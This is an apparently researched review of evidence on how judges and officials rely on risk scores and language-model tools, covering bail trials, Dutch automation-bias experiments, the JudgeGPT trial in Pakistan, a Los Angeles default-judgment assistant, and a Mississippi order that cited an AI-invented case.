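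The share of people released was almost the same without the score (74.8%) as with it (74.4%), because the score moved some decisions towards bail and others towards release, and these changes almost cancelled out. A study that counted only releases would have missed this influence. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also describes the average effect as negligible, but adds that the score made decisions about women more lenient and hardly affected decisions about men.

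### Did the score cause more mistakes?

A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by setting bail for someone who would have caused no trouble if released. The second mistake can't be observed in a single case, because nobody knows what that person would have done without bail.

Randomisation gets around this problem. Let *G* be the share of defendants who would behave well if released. It should be about the same in both groups. Let *r* be the share whom the judge releases and who do behave well. The share who receive unnecessary bail is then *G* − *r*, and the effect of the score on it is

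$$(G - r_{\text{with}}) - (G - r_{\text{without}}) = r_{\text{without}} - r_{\text{with}}$$

The unknown *G* cancels out. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. In the group without the score, the judge releases 600 people who then behave well, and in the group with the score, 580. About 20 more people in the second group must have received unnecessary bail, although nobody can identify them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The result was the same for white and non-white defendants and for men and women. The researchers describe the estimates as relatively precise, but with fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the trial could easily have missed a change of two or three percentage points.

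This is a useful test of over-reliance because the score did worse than the judges. Following it in every case would have led to many more unnecessary bail decisions, particularly for non-white defendants. If judges had deferred heavily to the score, some of that harm should have appeared in the cases where they saw it.

Whether the score is worse than the judges overall depends on how much an unnecessary bail decision counts relative to a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the judges were clearly better if an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 1.63 times as much. For violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35. The score was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. When they gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, it also recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judges did.

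These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of their method. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret it more strongly, as a well-powered null result.

### A second trial, in Utah

Judges in Utah make the first bail decision without a hearing. They read the charges and the arresting officer's account, usually a paragraph or two, and can search online for a criminal history. Because they have so little other information, we might expect them to defer more to a score or recommendation.

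*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the PSA with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. By the paper's counts, judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had not seen the score and 23.6% when they had. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance in a trial of this size.

But the judges remained much harsher than the recommendations. Without the score, they set bail in 52.7% of cases despite a recommendation to release. With the score, this fell only to 46.1%. If these are shares of all cases, as seems likely from the rest of the data, the judges' agreement with the recommendations rose from about 42% to 48%. That is almost the same increase as in Wisconsin, even though the Utah judges started much further from the recommendations.

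The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the more often Imai and colleagues' analysis favours the decisions made with the score, and they do not claim that the score improved decisions for everyone's purposes. They also point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge does not intervene, not whether intervening would help. For example, two defendants might each have a 40% chance of missing court if released without bail. Bail might cut the first defendant's chance to 10% and leave the second's at 40%. Both would get the same score, but there would be a case for bail only for the first. A judge who overrides a recommendation of bail because bail would do no good may therefore have assessed the case better than one who followed the score.

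### What happens after years of use?

Officials might defer more as they get used to a tool. The evidence from two American states suggests the opposite.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac, two economists whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that judges often overrode its recommendations and that its influence declined over time. They estimated that following every recommendation would have produced shorter sentences and less imprisonment, but slightly more reoffending. This estimate assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned people because of warning signs the score did not include, the estimate could understate the increase in reoffending.

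Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Releases increased immediately, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years, according to a study by Stevenson cited by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. Judges still had the scores, so seeing them was evidently not enough to keep judges following them. It is unclear whether the judges lost interest in the scores or reacted to particular defendants who reoffended.

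Pooling more studies does not make the answer much firmer. Viljoen and colleagues, also summarised in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, combined 22 observational studies of what happened when courts adopted risk scores. The odds of incarceration fell to 0.63 times their previous level, and the odds of reoffending fell to 0.85 times. If a court had been jailing 40% of defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean a substantial drop, to about 30%.

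However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak. A court that adopts a risk score may also change its bail rules or hire more supervision officers, which makes it hard to isolate the score's effect by comparing the years before and after. The pooled figures measure outcomes, so even if they are right, they do not show how often judges accepted wrong advice.

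### Whose scores do judges override?

In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. In Virginia, the offender's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures from the recommendation, but Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences than the recommendation implied.

An average override rate can hide a difference in how judges treat Black and white defendants. Suppose a court has equal numbers of Black and white defendants with low scores, and its judges override 30% of the scores for Black defendants and 10% of those for white defendants. The overall rate for these defendants is 20%, the same as if judges had overridden 20% of the scores in each group. The gap between the two rates gives the court a reason to look at the cases, but it does not prove bias, because judges may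 know relevant facts that are missing from the data.

Experiments with members of the public have found a similar pattern. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. They were more accurate with its advice than without it, but less accurate than the algorithm alone, so on average they would have been more accurate if they had followed it more. In another experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing the algorithm's.

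The evidence on race is mixed. In a 2024 review of 21 articles, Lawson and colleagues found little sign that risk scores affect racial groups differently, though they also said good studies were scarce. The Wisconsin trial found no significant racial difference in the score's effect on mistakes.

### When overriding helps

Some judges use their discretion well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 American bail judges who received cases at random, so each judge saw broadly similar defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some of these judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations.

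The researchers then collected facts from the case reports that could explain the difference, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. The better judges were less likely to release people who had aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did not predict misconduct particularly well. Adding the new facts to a statistical model improved its predictions of the better judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the others'. This suggests that the better judges were using relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the others were reacting to something less useful. The evidence is not conclusive, because there were only 62 judges.

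So a court can't improve its judges' overrides just by asking for more or fewer of them. It would need to know which facts led a judge to depart from the score, and whether those facts predict anything. If a judge writes "out-of-state address" as her reason, the court can test that reason against past cases.

How much harm an override does also depends on the tool. Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that bail judges give too much weight to the current charge, simulated replacing the judges' decisions with a machine-learning model's. They estimated that crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, could have fallen by up to 24.7% with no increase in the number of people jailed. If that estimate is right, judges who often overrode such a model would be relying on it too little. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the score performed worse than the judges, so they were right not to follow it more.

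### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested deference outside the courts with three survey experiments, two on Dutch citizens and one on civil servants. They argue that earlier studies of risk scores could not test automation bias properly, because those studies gave participants no contrary evidence to ignore and did not compare the scores with advice from a human.

Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. The researchers told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which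 to believe.

These are the shares who followed the score and dismissed the teacher who had the lowest one:

| Participants | Number | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead of following the advice. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants, although the two experiments together could reliably detect only a difference of around five percentage points or more. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants. They took part weeks after a scandal over wrongful fraud accusations in childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government, and a third of them mentioned the scandal.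 Among those who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

The experiments are evidence against a general preference for machine advice, but they can't show whether participants relied on the score too little or too much. If the score is 95% accurate, dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher might be the right choice, in which case most participants were wrong to reject that option. The experiments gave no accuracy for the written evaluation, so we can't compare participants' decisions with a correct answer.

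The task also differed from the flight simulations in which automation bias is well documented. Participants in the simulations used an aid that was usually right over many events, while the Dutch participants made one decision with an unfamiliar tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials could defer more after long experience with a system that works well.

### Is selective adherence real?

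In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. For some participants it was a typical Dutch surname, and for others it was El Amrani, which is common among people of Moroccan background. Selective adherence would mean following a low score more readily for El Amrani. Among participants of Dutch descent, the shares who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher were:

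| Participants and source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources, citizens dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher in 12.3% of cases and the Dutch teacher in 8.6%. A difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The result passes the usual 5% threshold only because the researchers predicted its direction in advance and tested for that direction alone.

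The evidence is even weaker for algorithms. Nearly all of the difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the difference was only one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice, because the gap between the consultant and algorithm results was not statistically significant. That gap could be due to chance, but the experiment gives little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm.

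Because El Amrani always had the lowest score, we also can't tell whether citizens were more willing to follow the score in her case or would have been more willing to dismiss her whatever her score. Sometimes giving her the highest score would help to separate these two explanations.

Civil servants were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, the opposite of what selective adherence predicts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that they may have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey linked to the government. The records from Kentucky and Virginia are more worrying than this experiment because they come from judges' actual decisions.

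### Does this rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance, and that this should ease fears of automation bias in the courts. The first conclusion seems right for risk scores in American criminal courts. Both trials, which used real cases, found that judges kept departing from the recommendations.

Frequent overrides alone are weak evidence that judges don't defer too much, since a judge can override often and still accept most of the wrong advice. The Wisconsin analysis is more convincing because it looked at mistakes, but it found no clear sign that the score made judges better at choosing which recommendations to override.

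Judges' strong prior views may also explain the small effects. Bail judges make the same kind of decision many times and often have a settled idea of who should be released. An official who is new to the job, or who must assess a technical question outside her expertise, has less reason to trust her first judgment. A trial measures only how its own judges respond. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Wisconsin data to simulate how the estimated effect changes when judges are more or less responsive to a score.

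Most of the field evidence is also American, and the review covers mainly studies in English. American judges may feel freer to override a score than officials whose managers monitor their compliance. The Dutch experiments partly fill this gap, but nobody lost a job because of the participants' choices, and no manager was checking their work.

The biggest difference between risk scores and newer tools is that a score contains very little, so the judge has to find the facts and write the reasons herself. In Wisconsin, the judge could read the police officer's account and form her own view of the case, which is probably why her view so often matched the score before she saw it. A judge who reads an AI summary instead of that account has much less to compare the advice with.

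## What happens when judges and court staff work with language models?

The best recent evidence comes from two studies published in 2026. A trial in Pakistan gave working judges a chatbot and found signs that their courts resolved more cases, but it could not show whether the decisions were right. A study in Los Angeles checked reviewers' work against correct answers and found that AI made them faster and more accurate, but the reviewers were law students working on one kind of case. In both studies, the researchers tested a tool they had helped build.

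### The JudgeGPT trial

JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the system searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes by keyword and gives the model the ten best-matching passages. The answer has footnotes that link to these passages.

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report a trial of JudgeGPT with 1,559 volunteers, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. They assigned the judges at random to three groups:

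| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Each course had six lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources.

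Judges with targeted training logged in to the tool 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges with generic training. The standard errors are small (about 3 logins and 13 prompts for the targeted group), but the totals exaggerate the effect of training because most of the targeted group got access up to 11 months earlier. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had logged in about three times as often as the others and sent at least four times as many prompts. Some of this use was for assignments in the targeted course that required AI, but the gap kept growing long after the three-week course ended.

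In a follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the control group said they used generative AI in their work at least weekly, so the control group does not show how judges work without AI. Targeted training raised that share by 13 percentage points, while generic training with access to JudgeGPT had no clear effect. This analysis includes only 1,070 of the 1,559 judges. Depending on how the missing judges would have answered, the effect of targeted training could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points.

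Mehmood and colleagues also checked whether the tool's influence had spread to the control group. Control judges in districts where colleagues used JudgeGPT heavily did not report using AI more or supporting it more. This check covers only survey answers, so it does not show whether their casework changed.

### What judges asked for

The chat logs are more informative than a survey because they record what judges typed. A language model sorted the conversations of 805 judges by task:

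| Request | Average share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| General questions about the law | 39.7% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 16.7% |
| Writing new text | 15.2% |
| Finding statutes or cases | 11.8% |
| Suggesting a ruling | 7.8% |
| Summarising or answering questions about a document | 4.2% |
| Critiques, translation and everything else | 4.6% |

In a separate classification, about 18% of conversations involved substantial delegation, meaning the judge supplied little beyond the facts and asked the model to choose the outcome, produce the reasons or write the decision. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" We can't tell from the logs how often judges adopted such answers, because the classification used only their prompts.

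Targeted training increased the share of conversations about improving and summarising text and reduced the share of general legal questions, which the course had warned were prone to hallucinated answers. It also seems to have led judges to ask more often for text that carried out a decision they had already made. These changes are improvements because a judge can compare an edited paragraph with her own draft, but may have to do the research herself to check an answer to an open legal question.

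### Did the courts resolve more cases?

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT with targeted training led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year in a district with a typical share of trained judges. This figure does not come from a comparison with the control group. Pakistan publishes case statistics by district, and the latest covered 2024, before the control group's course began. The researchers therefore compared districts by the share of their judges who had joined the first targeted course, in March 2024, and looked at how the number of resolved cases changed that year. Their estimate is

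$$\text{extra cases per district} = 9{,}239 \times \text{share of judges trained}$$

The median share was about 20%. Applied to 9,239 cases, that gives 1,848, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201. The 9,239 figure has a standard error of 600, so by chance alone the result could fall anywhere between about 1,600 and 2,100.

The true uncertainty is larger. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, and they had previously resolved as many cases as their colleagues, each of them must have resolved almost a third more:

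$$0.063 \div 0.20 \approx 0.32$$

Judges with targeted training sent about five prompts a week over their first 40 weeks, while judges in the trial typically decided more than 25 cases a week. So little use seems unlikely to have had such a large effect. The trained judges may also have used other AI tools more or taught their colleagues, but the estimate might instead reflect another change in those districts.

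Much else was changing in Pakistan's district courts, which closed 3.3 million cases in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. The analysis removes any increase that all districts shared, but not an increase from other causes that happened to be larger where more judges had trained. The trial randomized which volunteers trained first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. The researchers found no significant pre-trial differences between districts with high and low shares of trained judges, which is reassuring but does not rule out a difference in 2024.

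The summary statistics also list, without explanation, an average share of trained judges of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. If the main calculation used those values, a few districts could have had an enormous influence on it. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time. It was also positive when they used the number of trained judges instead of the share, but that estimate was much less certain, with a standard error about half its size.

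So the trial is strong evidence that targeted training makes judges use a tool more, and weaker evidence that the tool makes courts faster. The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves $38.50, but the estimate depends on the extra cases and leaves out the cost of the staff who built and maintained the tool.

### Were the decisions any good?

The researchers measured quality indirectly, through appeals and the judges' writing. The appeal rate fell slightly in districts where a larger share of judges had been trained. At the median share, the drop was less than 0.2 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of about 19, which could easily be due to chance. More importantly, appeals did not rise noticeably.

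Because few cases are appealed, the number of appeals would rise noticeably only if wrong decisions increased a lot. An average district has about 470 appeals a year. If wrong AI answers led to another 100 wrong decisions there, and one in ten of the losing parties appealed, that would add ten appeals, an increase of about 2%. Some parties may also leave a wrong decision unchallenged because they lack the money to appeal or find a fluent judgment persuasive. The data cover only appeals within the district courts and don't show how many succeeded. Mehmood and colleagues expect it to take several years before reversals can be studied properly.

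GPT-5-mini compared the writing quality of opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The estimate uses only 259 judges, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19 on a test that is more reliable with data this weak). Two Pakistani lawyers who rated a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

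However, the lawyers and the model saw only the opinions, and an opinion can be clear and well reasoned but leave out the document that should have decided the case. Judges also supplied the opinions as part of the course, so the opinions may not be typical of the judges' work. According to an appendix on ethics, access without targeted training may lower the quality of opinions. The trial's results do not show this, since the estimate for judges who had access without that training is positive, though very uncertain.

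The researchers also looked for language biased against women or in favour of Islam and found no clear effect. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase or decrease of about half the average gender bias score.

None of these measures shows how often judges accepted wrong answers. Lawyers could study this for at least some cases by checking a sample of JudgeGPT's answers in the saved conversations for mistakes and seeing whether the same mistakes appear in the judges' opinions.

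### An audit of unopposed debt cases

The Los Angeles study deals with default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles County Superior Court. The court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in these cases, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. As with an application to a regulator, no opposing party points out mistakes in the request.

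Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts. Three law students reviewed each case independently, and the majority view became the correct answer. They found that:

- 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.
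- 10% had inconsistent amounts that should have reduced the judgment.
- 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

Worledge and colleagues estimate that Los Angeles may see over a thousand wrong judgments of this kind a year. Only about eight cases fell in the most serious category, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, or about 600 to 2,400 cases out of 30,000. The standard is also imperfect. For example, the students' initial answers on whether the debt was recent enough agreed 88% of the time.

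### From case file to recommendation

The Default Assistant checks a case against seven legal requirements. The researchers agreed on these with the court's judges and attorneys and divided each one into smaller questions. The assistant then works through these steps:

1. Software converts the scanned file, about 55 pages on average, into text and stores it page by page.
2. For each question, a search retrieves the four or ten pages closest in meaning.
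3. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables it needs to answer the question.
4. Software looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any it can't find.
5. The model uses the remaining quotations to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation.
6. The reviewer sees the recommendation, can open the cited page with the passage highlighted, and decides.

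A case that fails any of the smaller questions fails the whole requirement. The fourth step prevents invented quotations, but a real quotation may not prove the point, and another page may contradict it.

The checklist mostly settles what is relevant. In the invented care home case, the tool missed a letter suspending the staffing rule because the officer's question did not lead to it. Here, lawyers have already decided which facts matter, so the assistant only has to find them, such as the date of the last payment. But it won't look for anything not on the list. For example, none of the seven requirements would directly cover an exhibit suggesting that the defendant had settled the debt after the original lender wrote it off.

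### The test with law students

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training, and asked each to review 12 cases with or without the assistant. Both groups used the same checklist and had up to ten minutes per case. The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group, or 408 in total, which is about half of the 792 that 66 students would produce at 12 each. The paper gives no reason for the difference.

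On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster on each requirement. These are the results by requirement:

| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy of AI alone | Time saved | Reviews with a real defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment recent enough | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% | 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% | 14 |
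| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% | 19 |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% | 6 |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% | 0 |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% | 0 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% | 18 |

Gains were largest on requirements that involve searching many pages for a specific fact. Once the assistant has found a date, checking it takes a few seconds.

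Most of the improvement came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid cases. Each group made 1,428 decisions (204 reviews of seven requirements), and the published rates imply these numbers of errors:

| Error | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a requirement that was satisfied | 145 | 77 |
| Missing a real defect | 22 | 14 |
| **Total** | **167** | **91** |

About nine-tenths of the reduction therefore comes from fewer wrongful rejections, but the court's problem is that it fails to reject defective requests. In a random sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none on these grounds, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment. The students without AI found 67 of the 89 defects in their reviews, in cases where the court had found none. Much of the benefit available to the court might therefore come from a checklist and more time per case, with or without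 AI.

The only requirement with almost no gain in accuracy was whether the amounts in the request matched the complaint. Students with the assistant found 17 of the 18 real mismatches, compared with 11 for students without it, but they also wrongly rejected about five more valid requests, which nearly offset the gain. Finding more mismatches may still have been the study's most useful result for defendants, because a missed mismatch can mean paying too much, while a wrongful rejection usually means that the company has to justify or refile its request.

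Some of the other percentages depend on very few cases. The share of the most serious defects that students caught rose from 73% to 82%, but there were only 11 such defects, so the increase is a single case. Two of the seven requirements had no defects, so the improvement on those shows that the assistant prevented false alarms, but not whether it would help anyone notice a missing declaration.

### How often did students accept wrong advice?

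The published figures imply that the assistant gave about 106 wrong recommendations, or one for every two reviews. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of them. To estimate over-reliance, they counted cases where a student with the assistant accepted a wrong recommendation and a student without it answered correctly. They found a few for each requirement. This measure is close to the strict definition of over-reliance, but it uses another student's answer in place of what the same student would have decided alone.

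Students also rejected correct advice. If they caught at least 54 of the 106 wrong recommendations, they accepted at most 52, so at least 39 of their 91 errors must have come from rejecting a correct recommendation. They made only about 15 fewer errors than if they had followed every recommendation, and this difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore supports giving reviewers the assistant, but it is weak evidence that the reviewers improved on the assistant's own answers.

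The researchers also changed the defendants' names to suggest different races and genders. The assistant's average accuracy changed by less than 0.8 percentage points in every comparison. They ran this test on the assistant alone, so it does not show whether students followed its advice more readily for some defendants than for others.

### Ten minutes or four?

The students were allowed ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as the court's attorneys have. The reported times work out to an average of about 5.8 minutes per case without the assistant and 4.3 with it, so even the students who used the assistant took slightly longer than the court's attorneys.

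With a four-minute limit, reviewers without AI would often run out of time, which might increase the assistant's advantage in accuracy. The time savings would shrink, because both groups would use most of the four minutes. Reviewers with AI might also stop opening the cited pages and so catch fewer of the assistant's errors.

Court attorneys also have more experience than the students. They might recognise a wrong recommendation sooner, or check less after months of mostly good advice. The assistant was wrong about once every two cases, which gave the students a reason to stay alert. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but attorneys might be more likely to miss each one. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which could show how reliance changes with experience.

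### Where the evidence runs out

The two studies show that working judges will use a language model regularly if someone trains them, and that an assistant with checkable citations can improve accuracy on well-defined questions. They do not show that judges who use a general chatbot decide cases more accurately. JudgeGPT answered almost any legal question, while the Default Assistant answered only a fixed set that lawyers had written in advance.

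Smaller studies mostly find that AI saves time, but they provide less evidence that it improves the work. In an experiment by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), which Worledge and colleagues summarise, 59 law students drafted documents much faster with GPT-4, but the quality changed little. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a specialised model saved time for four intellectual property lawyers, but they did not measure accuracy. The Home Office trial with asylum officials also measured time much better than the quality of decisions.

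Readers may also overestimate how well they understand a document. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people without legal training an AI tool for reading court judgments. The participants finished their tasks faster than with an ordinary PDF and said they understood the decisions better, but their scores on comprehension questions were not reliably higher. This was a small test of lay readers, so it is weak evidence about judges.

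Neither of the main studies tested decisions that depend on discretion. Reasonable judges may disagree about bail or child custody, whereas there is a right answer to whether a request for default judgment matches the complaint. The Pakistani judges asked JudgeGPT about bail, but the trial did not measure whether its answers changed their decisions. The number of resolved cases would be the same even if the model made judges slightly more reluctant to grant bail.

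The two studies also did not test how experienced judges respond to advice that researchers knew was wrong. The students in Los Angeles saw wrong recommendations but were new to the work, and nobody recorded which of JudgeGPT's answers to the experienced judges in Pakistan were wrong.

### Do judges lose skills by using AI?

Some of the American judges surveyed in 2025 feared that clerks who get easy answers from AI will never learn to do research. We can't tell from the two studies whether those judges are right, because neither study retested people's skills after a long period of use.

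The fear is plausible given how judges used JudgeGPT. General questions about the law made up the largest share of their conversations, and answering such questions keeps a judge's knowledge of the law current. A judge who stops doing her own research on bail may lose the skill she needs to check the tool, such as noticing when an answer leaves out an exception. But using AI to correct grammar is unlikely to have this effect, and a judge who reads the cases in the footnotes might learn more law than she would without the tool.

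Long-term use of JudgeGPT was also less common than the early figures suggest. The number of people who logged in each month peaked at 692 in March 2025 and fell to 234 by May 2026, out of about 1,500 accounts. Some judges may have gone back to working without AI, and others may have switched to newer chatbots. Simply comparing judges who stopped with those who continued would be misleading, because the judges chose for themselves whether to keep using it.

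A court could get better evidence of lost skill by withholding the AI's advice in a random tenth of cases. The planned study in Los Angeles would suit this well because the requirements have correct answers. If attorneys became less accurate over the year in the cases without advice, while a group that never had the assistant did not, that would suggest they had lost skill. The JudgeGPT researchers could give their three groups the same legal problems to solve without AI, but any difference would be hard to detect because so many judges in the control group now use AI too.

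## How do unchecked AI errors get into official decisions?

AI errors usually reach an official decision through a draft that several people handle and nobody checks against its sources. The best-documented example is *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal case in Mississippi. A law clerk used a chatbot on a draft order in July 2025, and the court's orders still cited an invented case when an appeals court heard the dispute 13 months later.

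### The order of 20 July 2025

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity programmes and the discussion of "divisive concepts" in public schools and universities. Teachers, students and parents sued in June, arguing that it violated their constitutional rights. They asked Judge Henry Wingate for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that blocks a law for a few weeks until the court can hold a fuller hearing. He granted it on 20 July.

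Much of the order was invented. The table draws on the appeal court's findings as reported by Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, and by Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*:

| Content of the order | Problem | Where a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| 11 plaintiffs, including the Mississippi Library Association | They had never been parties | The complaint |
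| Two state education officials as defendants | Nobody had sued them in those roles | The complaint |
| Four phrases quoted from the law, including "critical race theory" | The law does not contain them | The law |
| Sworn declarations from four people | The people do not appear in the record | The court file |
| Three institutions that had already cancelled diversity programmes | No evidence in the record | The court file |
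| *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* (1974) | No such case exists | A legal database |

The state's lawyers reported errors two days later. On 23 July the court removed the order from the docket, the public list of filings, and replaced it with a corrected version dated 20 July. The new version dropped the invented facts but still cited *Cousins*. Reporters noticed almost at once. According to News From The States, Mississippi Today searched for the case and concluded that either it did not exist or the citation was wrong.

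Nobody removed the invented case from the corrected restraining order. On 18 August Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which would block parts of the law until the lawsuit ended. The injunction incorporated the corrected order by reference, so the invented case became part of a second order. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes a passage in which that court says the citation was "discovered" at the appeal hearing, on 31 August 2026. A newspaper had already questioned the citation in print the previous July.

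### The judge's explanation

Wingate at first declined to explain. The state asked him to put the original order back on the docket, but he refused, holding that he had no duty to "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected", as quoted by Ropes & Gray. He relied on a rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The original remained public only because the state had attached a copy to one of its motions.

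Wingate (2025) gave a fuller account in a letter of 21 October, after Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the committee that oversees the federal courts, wrote to him. He said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise public information on the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation checks, but he said this early draft had skipped review and "should have never been docketed".

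This account explains how the first order could have gone out unchecked, but not how *Cousins*, an invented case, got into the corrected version. The court already knew the draft was unreliable when it issued the corrected version. Either the usual review missed the case, or the court skipped the review a second time. Wingate's letter does not mention *Cousins*, which by then had been part of the injunction for two months.

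Calling the errors clerical is also hard to defend. A clerical error is normally a slip in recording a decision, such as a wrong date, and correcting it leaves the reasons intact. Wingate wrote that he meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the "core legal reasoning". But plaintiffs seeking a restraining order must show that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and the invented evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes would have directly supported that claim. The plaintiffs had also filed real declarations, so the order might have been justified without the invented evidence, but Wingate did not explain why, and the Fifth Circuit criticised him for that.

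Brewer (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* that one of the appeal judges asked at the hearing how the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. An outsider can rarely tell, because deleting a false sentence from an order does not show what the judge would have decided without reading it.

### What the Fifth Circuit objected to besides AI

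On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different district judge. The court criticized the invented material and, separately, legal analysis that would have been deficient even if every citation had been real. Press coverage often did not distinguish between these two sets of criticisms.

The main legal problem concerned a test from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on First Amendment (free speech) challenges to a whole law. A court must first work out everything the law covers, then compare its unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones. The challengers succeed only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026) reports that the panel found Wingate had treated the test as a formality, satisfied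 because the plaintiffs had named programmes and books that were "arguably on the chopping block".

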